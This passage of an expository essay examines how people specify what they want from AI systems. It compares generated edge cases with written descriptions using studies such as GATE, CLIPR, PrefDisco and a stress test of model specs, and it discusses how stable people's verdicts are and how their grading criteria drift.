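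Bary thinks that others drew too strong a conclusion from the experiment. Hardly anyone has practice at finding the point where a 5 stops being a 5, and more suitable questions are easy to think of. The algorithm also learned only from its queries, when it could have used ordinary labelled digits as well. These objections are fair, but the experiment persuaded many researchers that invented cases were useless in practice, and much of the field turned to pool-based selection.

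Language models have since solved part of the problem by writing cases that people can read. The owner of the sign-up form can see what ann+news@example.org is. But a person can understand a case completely and still be unable to decide on a verdict. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited 5 years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The description was clear, yet A received 53% of the choices, and when the same people saw the pair again, they departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time.

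Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hardest pairs also give the most information about where a person draws the line. A method for finding that line will therefore keep selecting cases where the person's answers are least reliable, whether those cases are smudged digits or clear English.

### Learning from unreliable answers

One response is to design learners that can cope with bad answers. Angluin and colleagues studied two kinds of imperfect respondent, one who sometimes says "I don't know" but is otherwise right, and one who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. To make the problem hard, they had an imaginary adversary choose which cases get the bad answers, up to a fixed limit, and asking again always produces the same answer. They still found efficient algorithms for some families of rules, including rules like "accept anything that has features A and B, or features C, D and E".

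For that family, the algorithms also need a second source of help that can check a finished rule and, if it is wrong, give a reliable counterexample. Nobody can do this for "help with homework, but do not do it for them", because checking the rule would require the full specification that the teacher is trying to produce. Angluin and colleagues could do without this check only for simpler rules, such as a single list of required features, and only if the respondent never gave a wrong verdict.

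Other theorists proposed *unreliable boundary queries*, a model in which answers may be wrong only for cases near the boundary. This is closer to how people behave than a model in which an adversary can interfere with any answer. It also gives a learner a reason to ask about cases a little way from the boundary, just as it could be better to ask about the dotted address than the plus sign.

The work by Angluin and colleagues also supports giving people an "unsure" option, as PICK does. They proved that if a learner can efficiently learn a family of rules from a respondent who may give wrong verdicts, it can also do so from one who says "I don't know" instead. They also constructed a family that takes far more questions to learn when the respondent gives wrong verdicts than when the respondent says "I don't know." If a person guesses, the learner may treat the guess as a considered verdict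 and rule out the correct rule, which is worse than wasting a question on an "I don't know."

It is harder to decide what the specification should say about a case that someone has marked "unsure". Angluin and colleagues allow the final rule to treat such cases either way, reasoning that if nobody can tell whether a blurry digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. This reasoning is much less convincing when the decision is who gets a kidney, because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, the patients care which of them is chosen even if the person deciding is indifferent. A different learning model, which Angluin and colleagues credit to Frazier and others, requires the learner to reproduce all three answers, including "I don't know".

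If a teacher marks "fix my grammar" as unsure for the homework chatbot, the teacher might mean that either response is fine, or that the chatbot should leave such requests to a human. An "unsure" button records both meanings the same way, so it needs a follow-up question.

### Staying close to real cases

Another reply to Lang and Baum is to invent only cases that resemble real ones. In 2012 Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues proposed *local membership queries*, which must be close to a real example. If a case is a list of *n* features that are each present or absent, an *r*-local query differs from some real example in at most *r* of them. The value of *r* can range from 0, where the learner can query only real examples, to *n*, where it can query any case, as in the usual account of the digits experiment.

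Bary reports that Awasthi and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that each additional permitted change makes the learner more powerful. But Bary found that even one change can help a great deal. Under certain conditions, it makes a family of rules efficiently learnable that otherwise would not be, assuming that another well-known learning problem is as hard as researchers believe. Bary also asked people who were labelling the sentiment of tweets for additional information of roughly this kind, and the resulting program did better with fewer tweets.

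The two bread thefts are a local query in this sense, since the bakery scenario changes one feature of the supermarket scenario.

With text, changing a feature is not the same as changing the case. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, give the example of a program that represents a sentence by the words it contains. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" look identical to such a program, and many lists of words don't correspond to any sentence. They therefore edited the sentences themselves:

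1. Start with ten labelled sentences.
2. Mark the verbs, nouns and adjectives in one of them as replaceable.
3. Find the ten words closest in meaning and use to each marked word, and keep only replacements that preserve the grammar.
4. Make about four replacements in a row, each time moving towards sentences that the current classifier finds hardest to label.
5. Get labels for the most uncertain results, add them to the training set and repeat.

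This worked significantly better than swapping in synonyms on five collections of sentences covering sentiment, subjectivity and hate speech. The guided edits also changed a sentence's correct label more often than random edits did. An edited sentence that is nearly the same as the original but has the opposite label is the textual equivalent of our bakery example.

Zarecki and Markovitch used trained models instead of people to label the sentences, because every run produced new ones. The models' accuracies were between 86.2% and 94.5%, so the experiment shows that edited sentences are useful to a learner that gets reasonably good labels. It doesn't show whether people would label the sentences reliably, which was the difficulty Lang and Baum had with the digits.

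### Cases the person had not thought of

Local queries are also less likely to surprise the teacher, who might have thought of most small edits to a familiar case without help. A language model isn't limited to small edits, and the argument assumes that the cases it writes will be both new to the person and relevant.

The evidence for this is mixed, and some of it concerns criteria rather than cases. In EvalGen's experiments, eight of the nine participants were pleased that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. So the suggestions were useful, but participants also recognised them at once. When people rated criteria for *EvalAgent* (2025), a system that derives them from web pages, they found those a language model produced from a plain prompt mostly obvious, and the system's own criteria less obvious but still useful.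 A generator may need outside material to go beyond what the person would have listed anyway.

An obvious criterion can still lead to an unexpected case. Everyone who worked on the *a*'s and *b*'s problem knew what an even position was, but many still missed what would happen to *aba*. In the EvalGen study, too, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated. Those outputs came from a model attempting the actual task, though, and weren't generated to be surprising.

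### Whether people stand by their verdicts

The experiments with kidney patients are the most direct test. In the larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice.

Three of these pairs had an obvious answer, and people chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, the figures were 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. The usual patient is the one a person chose at least half the time, so the lowest possible score is 50%, and 86% indicates less consistency than it seems to. People also differed widely. Some never changed their answer on a contested pair, others split evenly, and only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

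Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on the pair described above. These departures were most common when the two patients ranked nearly equal by the person's own priorities, as estimated from their other choices.

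This makes a pair like the bread thefts less informative. Suppose someone has the same underlying view of both thefts but gives a verdict that departs from it 14% of the time. Their two verdicts will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), and each time it will look as if the shop mattered. If we asked about each theft three separate times and took the majority verdict, the figure would fall to about 10%. That assumes the departures are independent, as they might be if they came from passing moods.

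Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder ones. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted a lot than for people who were steady in both. For most of the sessions used for training, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse over time.

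A person may change their verdict on a case without changing their priorities. When Zhang and colleagues had researchers rate the same research idea again, typically about three weeks later, the reliability of the overall score was only 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A person's score would have had to move by more than 4.4 points out of 10 for anyone to be confident that their opinion had changed. But the importance of originality, clarity and the other qualities stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues estimated that importance for the whole group, so changes in individual priorities could have cancelled out.

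They also tuned a system for suggesting research ideas to the first set of ratings. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. That correction is uncertain because the average rise in the repeated idea's ratings, 0.44 points, could have been chance. Still, anyone who tunes a system to one round of verdicts should check it against a later round.

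These studies lasted weeks and each used one type of question, and participants in the kidney experiments had nothing at stake. A teacher's views about homework may be steadier than a member of the public's views about transplants, or they may be less steady, since few teachers have had to decide whether a chatbot may correct punctuation.

### Criteria drift

In all these experiments, people changed their verdicts without being given new facts about the case. Shankar and colleagues noticed an effect that matters more for specifications, *criteria drift*, in which judging cases can itself change the standard people apply. People work out the criteria they need for grading outputs by doing the grading.

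Participants sometimes added a criterion and sometimes kept a criterion's wording but changed what they meant by it. Two participants whose criterion required extracted entities to be proper nouns at first failed any output that included anything else. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to pass those in which *most* entities were proper nouns. A third participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had only mentioned #Nike.

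Participants responded differently to their own drift. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A program that learned from this participant's verdicts would have treated both grades as their real opinion.

The study had only nine participants, who worked on a borrowed task for a short time, so it can't show how common drift is or how many verdicts it affects. Criteria could settle after a few hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find out what mistakes their pupils make.

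### Discovering a preference or forming one

The grades alone can't show why some participants relaxed the proper-noun rule. Grading may have helped them discover a preference they already had, if they realised they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun. Or it may have helped form a new preference, if they got used to the model's mistakes and lowered their standards.

Many of the steadier participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what they cared about, or they might have been tired. A specification should follow their later verdicts if they were learning and their early ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which it was from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

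If the person is *discovering* a preference, they would have reached much the same view after judging a different set of good cases. More cases should then bring the specification closer to what the person wanted all along, and later verdicts can replace earlier ones. If the person is *forming* a preference, different cases might have led them to a different view, so whoever chose the cases has some influence over the result, even if they only meant to ask questions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction always constructs preferences to some extent. On this view, a high rate of satisfied preferences is poor evidence that a system serves people well, because the system may have shaped what they want.

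It isn't necessarily bad if a person forms a preference while judging cases. Someone who has never thought about chatbots and homework has to form a view somehow, and working through varied cases is probably a better way than most. The danger is a one-sided set of cases. If most of the generated cases were about pupils cheating, they could make a teacher stricter, and the teacher's verdicts would then appear to show that the teacher had wanted strictness all along.

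An experiment could partly distinguish the two. Researchers could randomly assign teachers to judge different sets of cases, then give everyone the same final set. If the groups' final verdicts differed systematically, the choice of earlier cases must have influenced them. Similar verdicts would suggest discovery, although the different sets could also have influenced the teachers in the same way. The kidney studies were not designed to make this comparison.

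Someone writing a specification can at least record the reason and date for each verdict, and show people their conflicting verdicts side by side. Suppose a teacher allows the request "fix my grammar" on Monday, then forbids it after reading twenty more requests. If the teacher had forgotten on Monday that grammar counts towards the mark, that verdict was a mistake and the specification should drop it. If the teacher has since become stricter, Monday's verdict wasn't a mistake, and someone has to decide which standard should apply to the pupils.

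## Generated cases against users' own descriptions of what they want

Instead of judging cases, a teacher could spend the same time writing a careful description of how the chatbot should treat pupils. The main direct test of these two options is the GATE study by Li and colleagues, which came out as a preprint in 2023 and, in a revised version, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. GATE covers any method in which a language model questions someone and uses the replies to predict what they want. Edge cases were one of the kinds of question tested, and some other kinds did better.

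### Effort and accuracy

Li and colleagues wanted specifications that people can produce easily and that let a model predict their verdicts. Write *f* for what the person wants, *s* for the specification they produce, and *f̂*(*s*) for the predictions a model makes from it. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible, on average across people:

α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

*C* is the effort needed to produce the specification, measured for example by the number of words the person types. *A* is the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's verdicts over a set of cases. The weights α and β determine how much effort and accuracy count.

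Suppose a model misjudges 20% of cases after reading a user's 100-word paragraph, and 25% after reading ten one-word verdicts. The paragraph is better only if we value five percentage points of accuracy more than saving 90 words of typing. GATE doesn't calculate a weighted sum of error and typing. Li and colleagues avoided choosing weights by giving everyone five minutes and comparing accuracy.

### The formats

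The prompt asks GPT-4 for the most informative edge case and tells it to address a different aspect of the task each time. For news articles, the prompt also tells it to favor breadth over depth. A very similar prompt produces yes/no or open questions instead.

Other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for news articles only, gave verdicts on real articles. The last three columns show how many people used each format.

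| Format | What the person did | Articles | Bread | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Judged cases that GPT-4 invented | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Yes/no questions | Answered questions such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Open questions | Answered questions about, for example, their hobbies | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Written paragraph | Described their preferences unaided | 30 | 30 | 26 |
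| Random articles | Judged articles drawn at random | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based selection | Judged articles that a program selected | 31 | – | – |

The paragraph writers were asked to give as much detail as possible and, for email addresses, were advised to think about which symbols to allow and where.

For pool-based selection, the program grouped similar articles into 15 clusters and took an article from each cluster in turn. The aim was variety, rather than finding the articles whose verdicts would be most informative. In trials with simulated readers, however, choosing the articles that a model was least sure about worked no better.

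In the articles domain, GPT-4's "edge cases" were invented headlines with short descriptions, such as one about yoga and mental health. When we know nothing about someone's taste, plausible rules for what they like disagree about almost any article, so nearly any article is an edge case, even one that looks ordinary.

The formats also overlap. In the yes/no format, GPT-4 asked whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread if you can afford to buy it but the shop is closed, which is practically an edge case. The participant said no, explaining that the thief would have to damage the shop. People could add reasons in every format.

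The difference is clearer for email addresses. One participant answered a yes/no question about whether to allow subdomains or special characters such as plus signs and underscores, and the short reply settled all three. But the participant who rejected the complete address user.name+alias@example.co.uk later accepted user.name@123-example.com. The second answer shows that the dot in the name wasn't the problem, but we still can't tell whether the participant objected to the plus sign or to the .co.uk ending. Combining several unusual features in one case can leave this kind of doubt, which is a reason to change one feature at a time, as in the two bread thefts.

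### Measuring how well GPT-4 predicted people's answers

The study had 388 participants. Li and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and added some computer science students for the email task. Each person used one format in one domain for five minutes and then judged a test set of 16 articles, 28 bread-theft scenarios or 54 email addresses.

GPT-4 received the person's paragraph or transcript and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each test case. The score, *p*(correct), was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 estimated 0.8, the score was 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

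People disagreed about many of the test cases, so there were differences between users to learn. The average entropy of their answers was 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77% to 23% split between two answers.

Li and colleagues measured how much the score had improved after each minute, compared with GPT-4's predictions before it knew anything about the person, and took the area under the curve. Suppose one format raises the score by 0.10 in the first minute and adds nothing afterwards, while another raises it by 0.02 every minute. Both reach 0.10 after five minutes, but if we join the points with straight lines, the areas are 0.45 and 0.25. The measure rewards fast learning, which makes sense if people may lose patience after a minute or two, but matters less to a teacher willing to spend the whole five minutes.

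### Results for edge cases and for questions

Edge cases significantly improved GPT-4's predictions in all three domains. They were the only format that did for email addresses, where the improvements from yes/no questions and open questions could have been due to chance.

Open questions did best overall when the formats were compared with the person's own written paragraph. They significantly beat the paragraph on articles and email addresses, and on articles they also beat both ways of labelling real examples. On bread, no format differed significantly from the paragraph.

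On email addresses, open questions beat users' paragraphs but didn't clearly beat no information at all, because GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse after it read the paragraphs than before. This may have been chance, but some people also described rules they didn't hold. For example, one participant's description ruled out .edu addresses, but the participant then accepted one.

Edge cases probably scored below users' written paragraphs on articles, on bread, or on both, though perhaps only slightly. This is an inference from the preprint, where Li and colleagues reported that, measured by area, GATE formats beat the paragraph in 7 of 10 settings and yes/no questions beat it in every setting. It isn't clear what the ten settings were, since three formats in three domains make nine. But the three settings where a format didn't beat the paragraph must have involved edge cases or open questions.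 Open questions beat it on articles and email addresses, and edge cases must have beaten it on email addresses, where they helped and the paragraph didn't.

GATE's advantage is smaller under other ways of scoring. Its formats generally still beat the baselines when only the score at the end of five minutes counts, but not always significantly. Much of their advantage came from early gains that then levelled off. Li and colleagues also checked how well GPT-4 ranked the cases a person accepted above those they rejected, regardless of the exact probabilities. By this measure, the improvements were smaller, particularly for open questions, and varied more between people.

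In the 2023 abstract, Li and colleagues gave both open questions and "informative edge cases" as examples of formats whose answers are often more informative than written prompts or labels. The 2025 abstract makes this claim only for open questions. The body of the 2025 version adds that some other GATE format also beat the baselines on articles and email addresses, but doesn't say which. GATE therefore doesn't show that generated edge cases generally work better than people's own descriptions.

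Open questions have an obvious advantage on articles, because someone who names five online forums they read has told GPT-4 about many possible articles, while a verdict on one headline about yoga mostly concerns yoga. Edge cases may have helped with email addresses because people might not think about subdomains or hyphens until they see an example. Li and colleagues did not test these explanations.

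### Effort, confidence and changed minds

Edge cases do better if we also consider effort. People rated how mentally demanding the format they used was on a scale from 1 to 7, and they generally found judging examples and answering yes/no questions easier than writing a paragraph. If α, the weight given to effort, is large enough, edge cases could be the better choice even when they predict a little less accurately. Li and colleagues reported effort and accuracy separately, so we can't tell from the study how large α would have to be.

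The paragraph writers also overestimated how much they had covered. Before seeing the test cases, they rated the coverage of their paragraphs at 5.3 out of 7 for articles and 5.4 for bread. Afterwards, the averages fell to 3.9 and 4.8. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so we shouldn't read too much into the exact size of the fall. But it was larger for the articles, which came from popular newspapers and magazines, than for the bread scenarios, which Li and colleagues had written, so strange test cases probably don't fully explain it. A teacher who feels that a description is complete should probably try it on some real requests before relying on that feeling.

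Participants also rated how much the format had raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The GATE formats were rated higher on this for bread and email addresses than for articles. These ratings support the idea that a generator can find unfamiliar cases, but they are self-reports.

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after writing a paragraph with the share who said yes after using a GATE format. The shares were similar, so they concluded that talking to GPT-4 had not changed people's preferences. This is some evidence that people were discovering their preferences rather than forming them.

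However, the comparison could miss quite large changes. If equal numbers of people became stricter and more lenient about stealing bread, the shares would stay the same. Combining all three GATE formats would also have diluted any effect of edge cases alone. For a single bread scenario that divides people evenly, the difference between 30 paragraph writers and 91 GATE users has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, though a consistent shift across many scenarios would be easier to see. And because the prompt asked GPT-4 for varied cases, the result is weak evidence about whether a one-sided set would influence people.

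### Changing the model

GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so a format might have scored well because it suited GPT-4. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a later model. Results were similar for articles and bread, and open questions still significantly beat every baseline on articles. But results were weaker for email addresses, where open questions fell behind.

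Li and colleagues thought that GPT-4o was more easily misled than GPT-4 by participants' mistaken answers. In their example, GPT-4 asked a participant whether an email address should contain at least one dot after the @, and the participant said no. The participant later accepted user@domain.edu, which has a dot. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address.

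Yet the participant may not have made a mistake. "No" could mean that an address doesn't need a dot, which is consistent with accepting one that has a dot. GPT-4o seems to have taken the answer to mean that dots were forbidden. If GPT-4 had instead asked whether to accept ann@example, the reply would have been much harder to misread. This one example can't explain the whole result, but it illustrates an advantage of edge cases that may not appear in the averages.

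Li and colleagues also tried Mixtral, a model with freely available weights, on the articles task. It did about as well as GPT-4 both at asking yes/no questions and at making predictions, but it tended to keep asking about whatever topic came up first. One participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten questions later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for challenging times, for instance "in a post-apocalyptic scenario". Li and colleagues did not test edge cases written by Mixtral.

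### What the study did not compare

The paragraph writers did not write edge cases. Generated edge cases apparently beat a paragraph for email addresses, which could be because GPT-4 thought of cases that the person would have missed. But it may also be because judging concrete cases is easier than stating rules, whoever writes the cases. A teacher who spent five minutes listing awkward requests and saying what the chatbot should do about each might do just as well. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed another group who wrote and judged their own cases.

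The study also had no group that wrote a paragraph and then judged cases GPT-4 had based on it. Many people would use a generator this way, and it might combine the breadth of a description with the precision of a verdict. Nor was there a group that judged cases GPT-4 had invented without being asked to make them informative, so we can't tell how much the request for the "most informative" case contributed.

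The test sets matter too. Li and colleagues wrote the bread scenarios to reflect a wide range of moral philosophies, and the email addresses to test many different requirements, including special characters, foreign letters and length. If someone's paragraph covered ordinary addresses well but left out foreign letters, it would do worse on these tests than on most sign-up forms. This could favour formats that bring up unusual features, as edge cases are designed to do. Edge cases had no such advantage on the articles, which Li and colleagues collected rather than wrote.

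The groups were also small, with 19 to 31 people each. The study found no significant difference between paragraphs and edge cases on bread, but it may have been too small to show which worked better.

### Labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts

Other researchers have compared verdicts with descriptions using existing cases rather than generated ones. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people who weren't programmers to build filters for YouTube comments they didn't want to see. Each person spent up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling comments, writing rules, and writing a prompt for a language model.

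Prompts were generally the fastest method and produced the best filters, mainly because those filters caught more of the unwanted comments. Written descriptions seem to have done better here than in GATE, but participants had labelled 100 comments, to provide a test set, before they used any of the methods. Anyone who wrote a prompt had already seen many of the comments they would need to describe. As we saw with criteria drift, judging examples can help people work out their standards, so the labelling may have improved the prompts. Participants could also revise their prompts, while those in GATE submitted a single paragraph.

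People found labelling easiest when they had a clear intuition but couldn't define what they wanted. They preferred rules for filtering out specific topics or events, and prompts when their preferences were general and fairly well defined. All three methods became difficult when people tried to refine their filters. With prompts, performance often stopped improving within five minutes, and some people responded by adding comments that the filter had got wrong to their descriptions, along with their own verdicts.

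### CLIPR: turning answers into rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, compared GATE with their own system, CLIPR, using newer models. CLIPR learns what someone wants from a household assistant as follows:

1. A language model reads some sample requests with several possible responses to each, but does not see which responses the person prefers.
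2. It looks for qualities on which the responses differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the person about them.
3. It turns the answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
4. It makes decisions with these rules and asks another question if its accuracy drops unexpectedly.
5. It accepts a change to the rules only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions it has already made.

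Thirty people aged 18 to 30 each answered up to five open questions about their kitchen preferences, and both CLIPR and GATE used the answers. CLIPR then chose the preferred response in 84.0% of scenarios similar to the samples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar scenarios the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In this study, "GATE" means only open questions, with a model reading the raw transcript. Both systems started from the same kind of answers, so the study is mostly evidence about how to use answers once they are collected. Writing the answers up as rules may help, but CLIPR could also ask for more information when it did badly, so the rules may not account for all of its advantage. Hyk and Saisubramanian also held the preference profile fixed across methods, so the comparison excluded changes of mind.

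Their tests with simulated users come closer to comparing cases with questions. In one condition, the model saw 10 or 11 sample cases with the right answers. In another, it asked open questions in the style of GATE, over up to 15 exchanges. The figures are averages over four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Task | No information | Cases with answers | Open questions | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
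| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 82.8% | 64.0% | 83.3% |
| Tidying a house | 28.0% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 27.4% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

Cases did much better than open questions on kitchen requests and much worse on fetching objects. In the fetching task, the simulated user had a strict order of preference in each of ten categories, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Eleven cases are too few to reveal all ten rankings, whereas a user can state a complete ranking in a single answer. Cases probably work better when the answers to a few of them predict the answers to many others.

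The answers to these cases came from a fixed profile, whereas a person judging similar cases would make mistakes. The cases also weren't edge cases that a model wrote for a particular person. The results still suggest that we shouldn't expect one format to be best for every task.

### Questions that make things worse

Asking questions can also make a model serve the user less well than if it had asked nothing. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) found this in a test of "just-in-time" personalisation, where a model has no history with the user and must learn what they want during the conversation. (The first author is Shuyue Stella Li, not Belinda Li of GATE.) The researchers gave 21 models questions from ten existing test sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. A simulated user had hidden preferences about the answer, such as how much jargon it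 should contain, and the model could ask up to five questions before replying.

A model scored 0 if its reply suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 if it did as well as when the model knew all the user's preferences in advance. The score was below zero in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test set (29.0%). Models typically asked only one or two questions, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when models had to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more led to worse results on mathematics and science, although it helped with social reasoning. The extra questions may not have caused the worse results, because models also got fewer problems right when they received the user's preferences at the start.

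Similarly, the written paragraphs slightly worsened GPT-4's email predictions. More information about a person doesn't help if it is misleading or the model handles it badly. A fair test of edge cases should therefore include a group of people about whom the model gets no information, as GATE did.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in some of these comparisons. Li and colleagues repeated the GATE experiments with language models playing the participants. The formats that did well with real people tended to do well again for articles and email addresses, but not for the bread task. *PrefDisco* also relied on language models to write the grading criteria and score the replies. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. It tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a personalised research tool's output real users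 would dislike. None did better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time because there were two liked outputs for every disliked one.

Some recent experiments with real people and newer models test asking people questions. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared a system that asks people about the picture they want with people writing and revising their own prompts. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants answered clarifying questions that GPT-5 had written in advance. Neither study isolates generated edge cases, so the best direct evidence on how such cases compare with people's own descriptions still comes from 80 people who judged cases written by a 2023 model.

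## Finding contradictions and ambiguities in a written specification

Some of the people who wrote paragraphs for GATE described rules they didn't hold, and many overestimated how much they had covered. A language model can help check a written description by generating cases. Several readers, either people or other language models, apply the description to each case. If they reach different answers, a passage in the description may be faulty.

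The method follows from the definition of an edge case. A reader who applies a text to a case has to choose one interpretation, so each reader in effect supplies a candidate rule. A person can notice that two readers disagree without knowing the right answer.

### Contradictions, vague terms and missing rules

Suppose the homework chatbot's instructions include "always answer pupils' questions" and "never reveal the answer to a homework problem". These two principles contradict each other when a pupil asks whether 42 is the answer to question 3, and it is. If the chatbot confirms this, it reveals the answer, and if it declines, it leaves a question unanswered.

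The request "fix my grammar" exposes a vague term. Only one rule matters here, and readers differ over whether "help" covers corrections.

Suppose a pupil tells a homework chatbot that a classmate keeps threatening them after school. Instructions that cover only homework contain no rule for this. One reader might think the chatbot should keep to homework, while another might think it should urge the pupil to tell an adult.

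The repair depends on which kind of fault a case has exposed. A contradiction needs an exception or an order of priority, a vague term needs a definition, and a gap needs a new rule. The reasons readers give often show which kind it is. They tend to cite different rules when two principles conflict, and the same rule when a term is vague. When a rule is missing, they cite nothing, or stretch a rule meant for something else. The kinds aren't always easy to tell apart, though. Someone could blame the trouble over question 3 on the word "answer", since a hint might count as one.

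### The stress test of model specs

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such cases on a very large scale. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who had researchers rate ideas.) They worked as follows:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
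2. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's request that forces a trade-off between the two values. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the requests.
3. The generators also wrote two slanted versions of each request, in which the user already leans towards one of the values. Neutral requests put less pressure on a model. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, including about 300,000 that were different enough from one another to keep.
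4. Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.
5. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. A model then matched each real answer to this scale. Asking for a number directly had given inconsistent scores.
6. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

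In one request, a user asked for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its computing costs. A model can't easily do exactly what the user wants and also protect the business from a rash decision.

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, it is only 0.83, so one moderately unusual answer isn't enough to reach the threshold.

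At least two models differed substantially on more than 220,000 of the requests. The disagreement was much stronger, and involved most of the models, on more than 70,000. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues describe these as cases where some models favoured a value and others opposed it.

### Which violations rose by 5 to 13 times

Zhang and colleagues also reported that requests with high disagreement had 5 to 13 times the rate of specification violations. They measured this for five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) against OpenAI's model spec, which they chose because it was the only detailed one publicly available at the time. The figure does not measure how well Claude, Gemini or Grok follow their developers' specifications.

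Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole spec and labelled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous, so some of the "violations" are responses that the judges couldn't classify. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five responses passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
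|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The "5" and "13" both compare how often all five models failed, which is shown in the last column. That rate was 4.6 times higher on requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly than on random requests, which rounds to 5. The "13" comes from comparing the requests the OpenAI models disagreed on most, where all five models failed on 9.7%, with those they disagreed on least, where all five failed on 0.7%.

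Zhang and colleagues focused on this column because if five quite different responses all fail, perhaps no response could have passed. If only some of them fail, the spec could still be perfectly clear, since it may permit some of the responses and not others.

The table only weakly supports this argument. Among random requests with at least one failed response, all five responses failed about 5% of the time. Among requests that divided the OpenAI models, the figure was about 6%, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the increase in the last column therefore accompanies a general rise in failures. Even among the most disputed requests, more than 90% had at least one response that passed.

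The individual cases are more persuasive. The specification contradicts itself when someone asks for information that could be dangerous but also has uses in research, because providing it may break a safety rule and refusing may break the principle "assume best intentions". Another request concerned whether a company should charge less in poorer regions. One response stressed fairness and another the market, and both failed for not taking an objective point of view. The researchers point out that it isn't clear what an objective view of such a question would be.

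A request for home-made self-defence tools revealed a gap in the spec that the pass rates don't show. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but all five responses passed. The spec had no rule for preferring the more helpful refusals.

### Whether disagreement shows a fault in the text

Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't train their models to follow OpenAI's spec, so a disagreement between Claude and GPT-4.1 is weak evidence about that spec. The disagreement may come from different aims, training data or methods.

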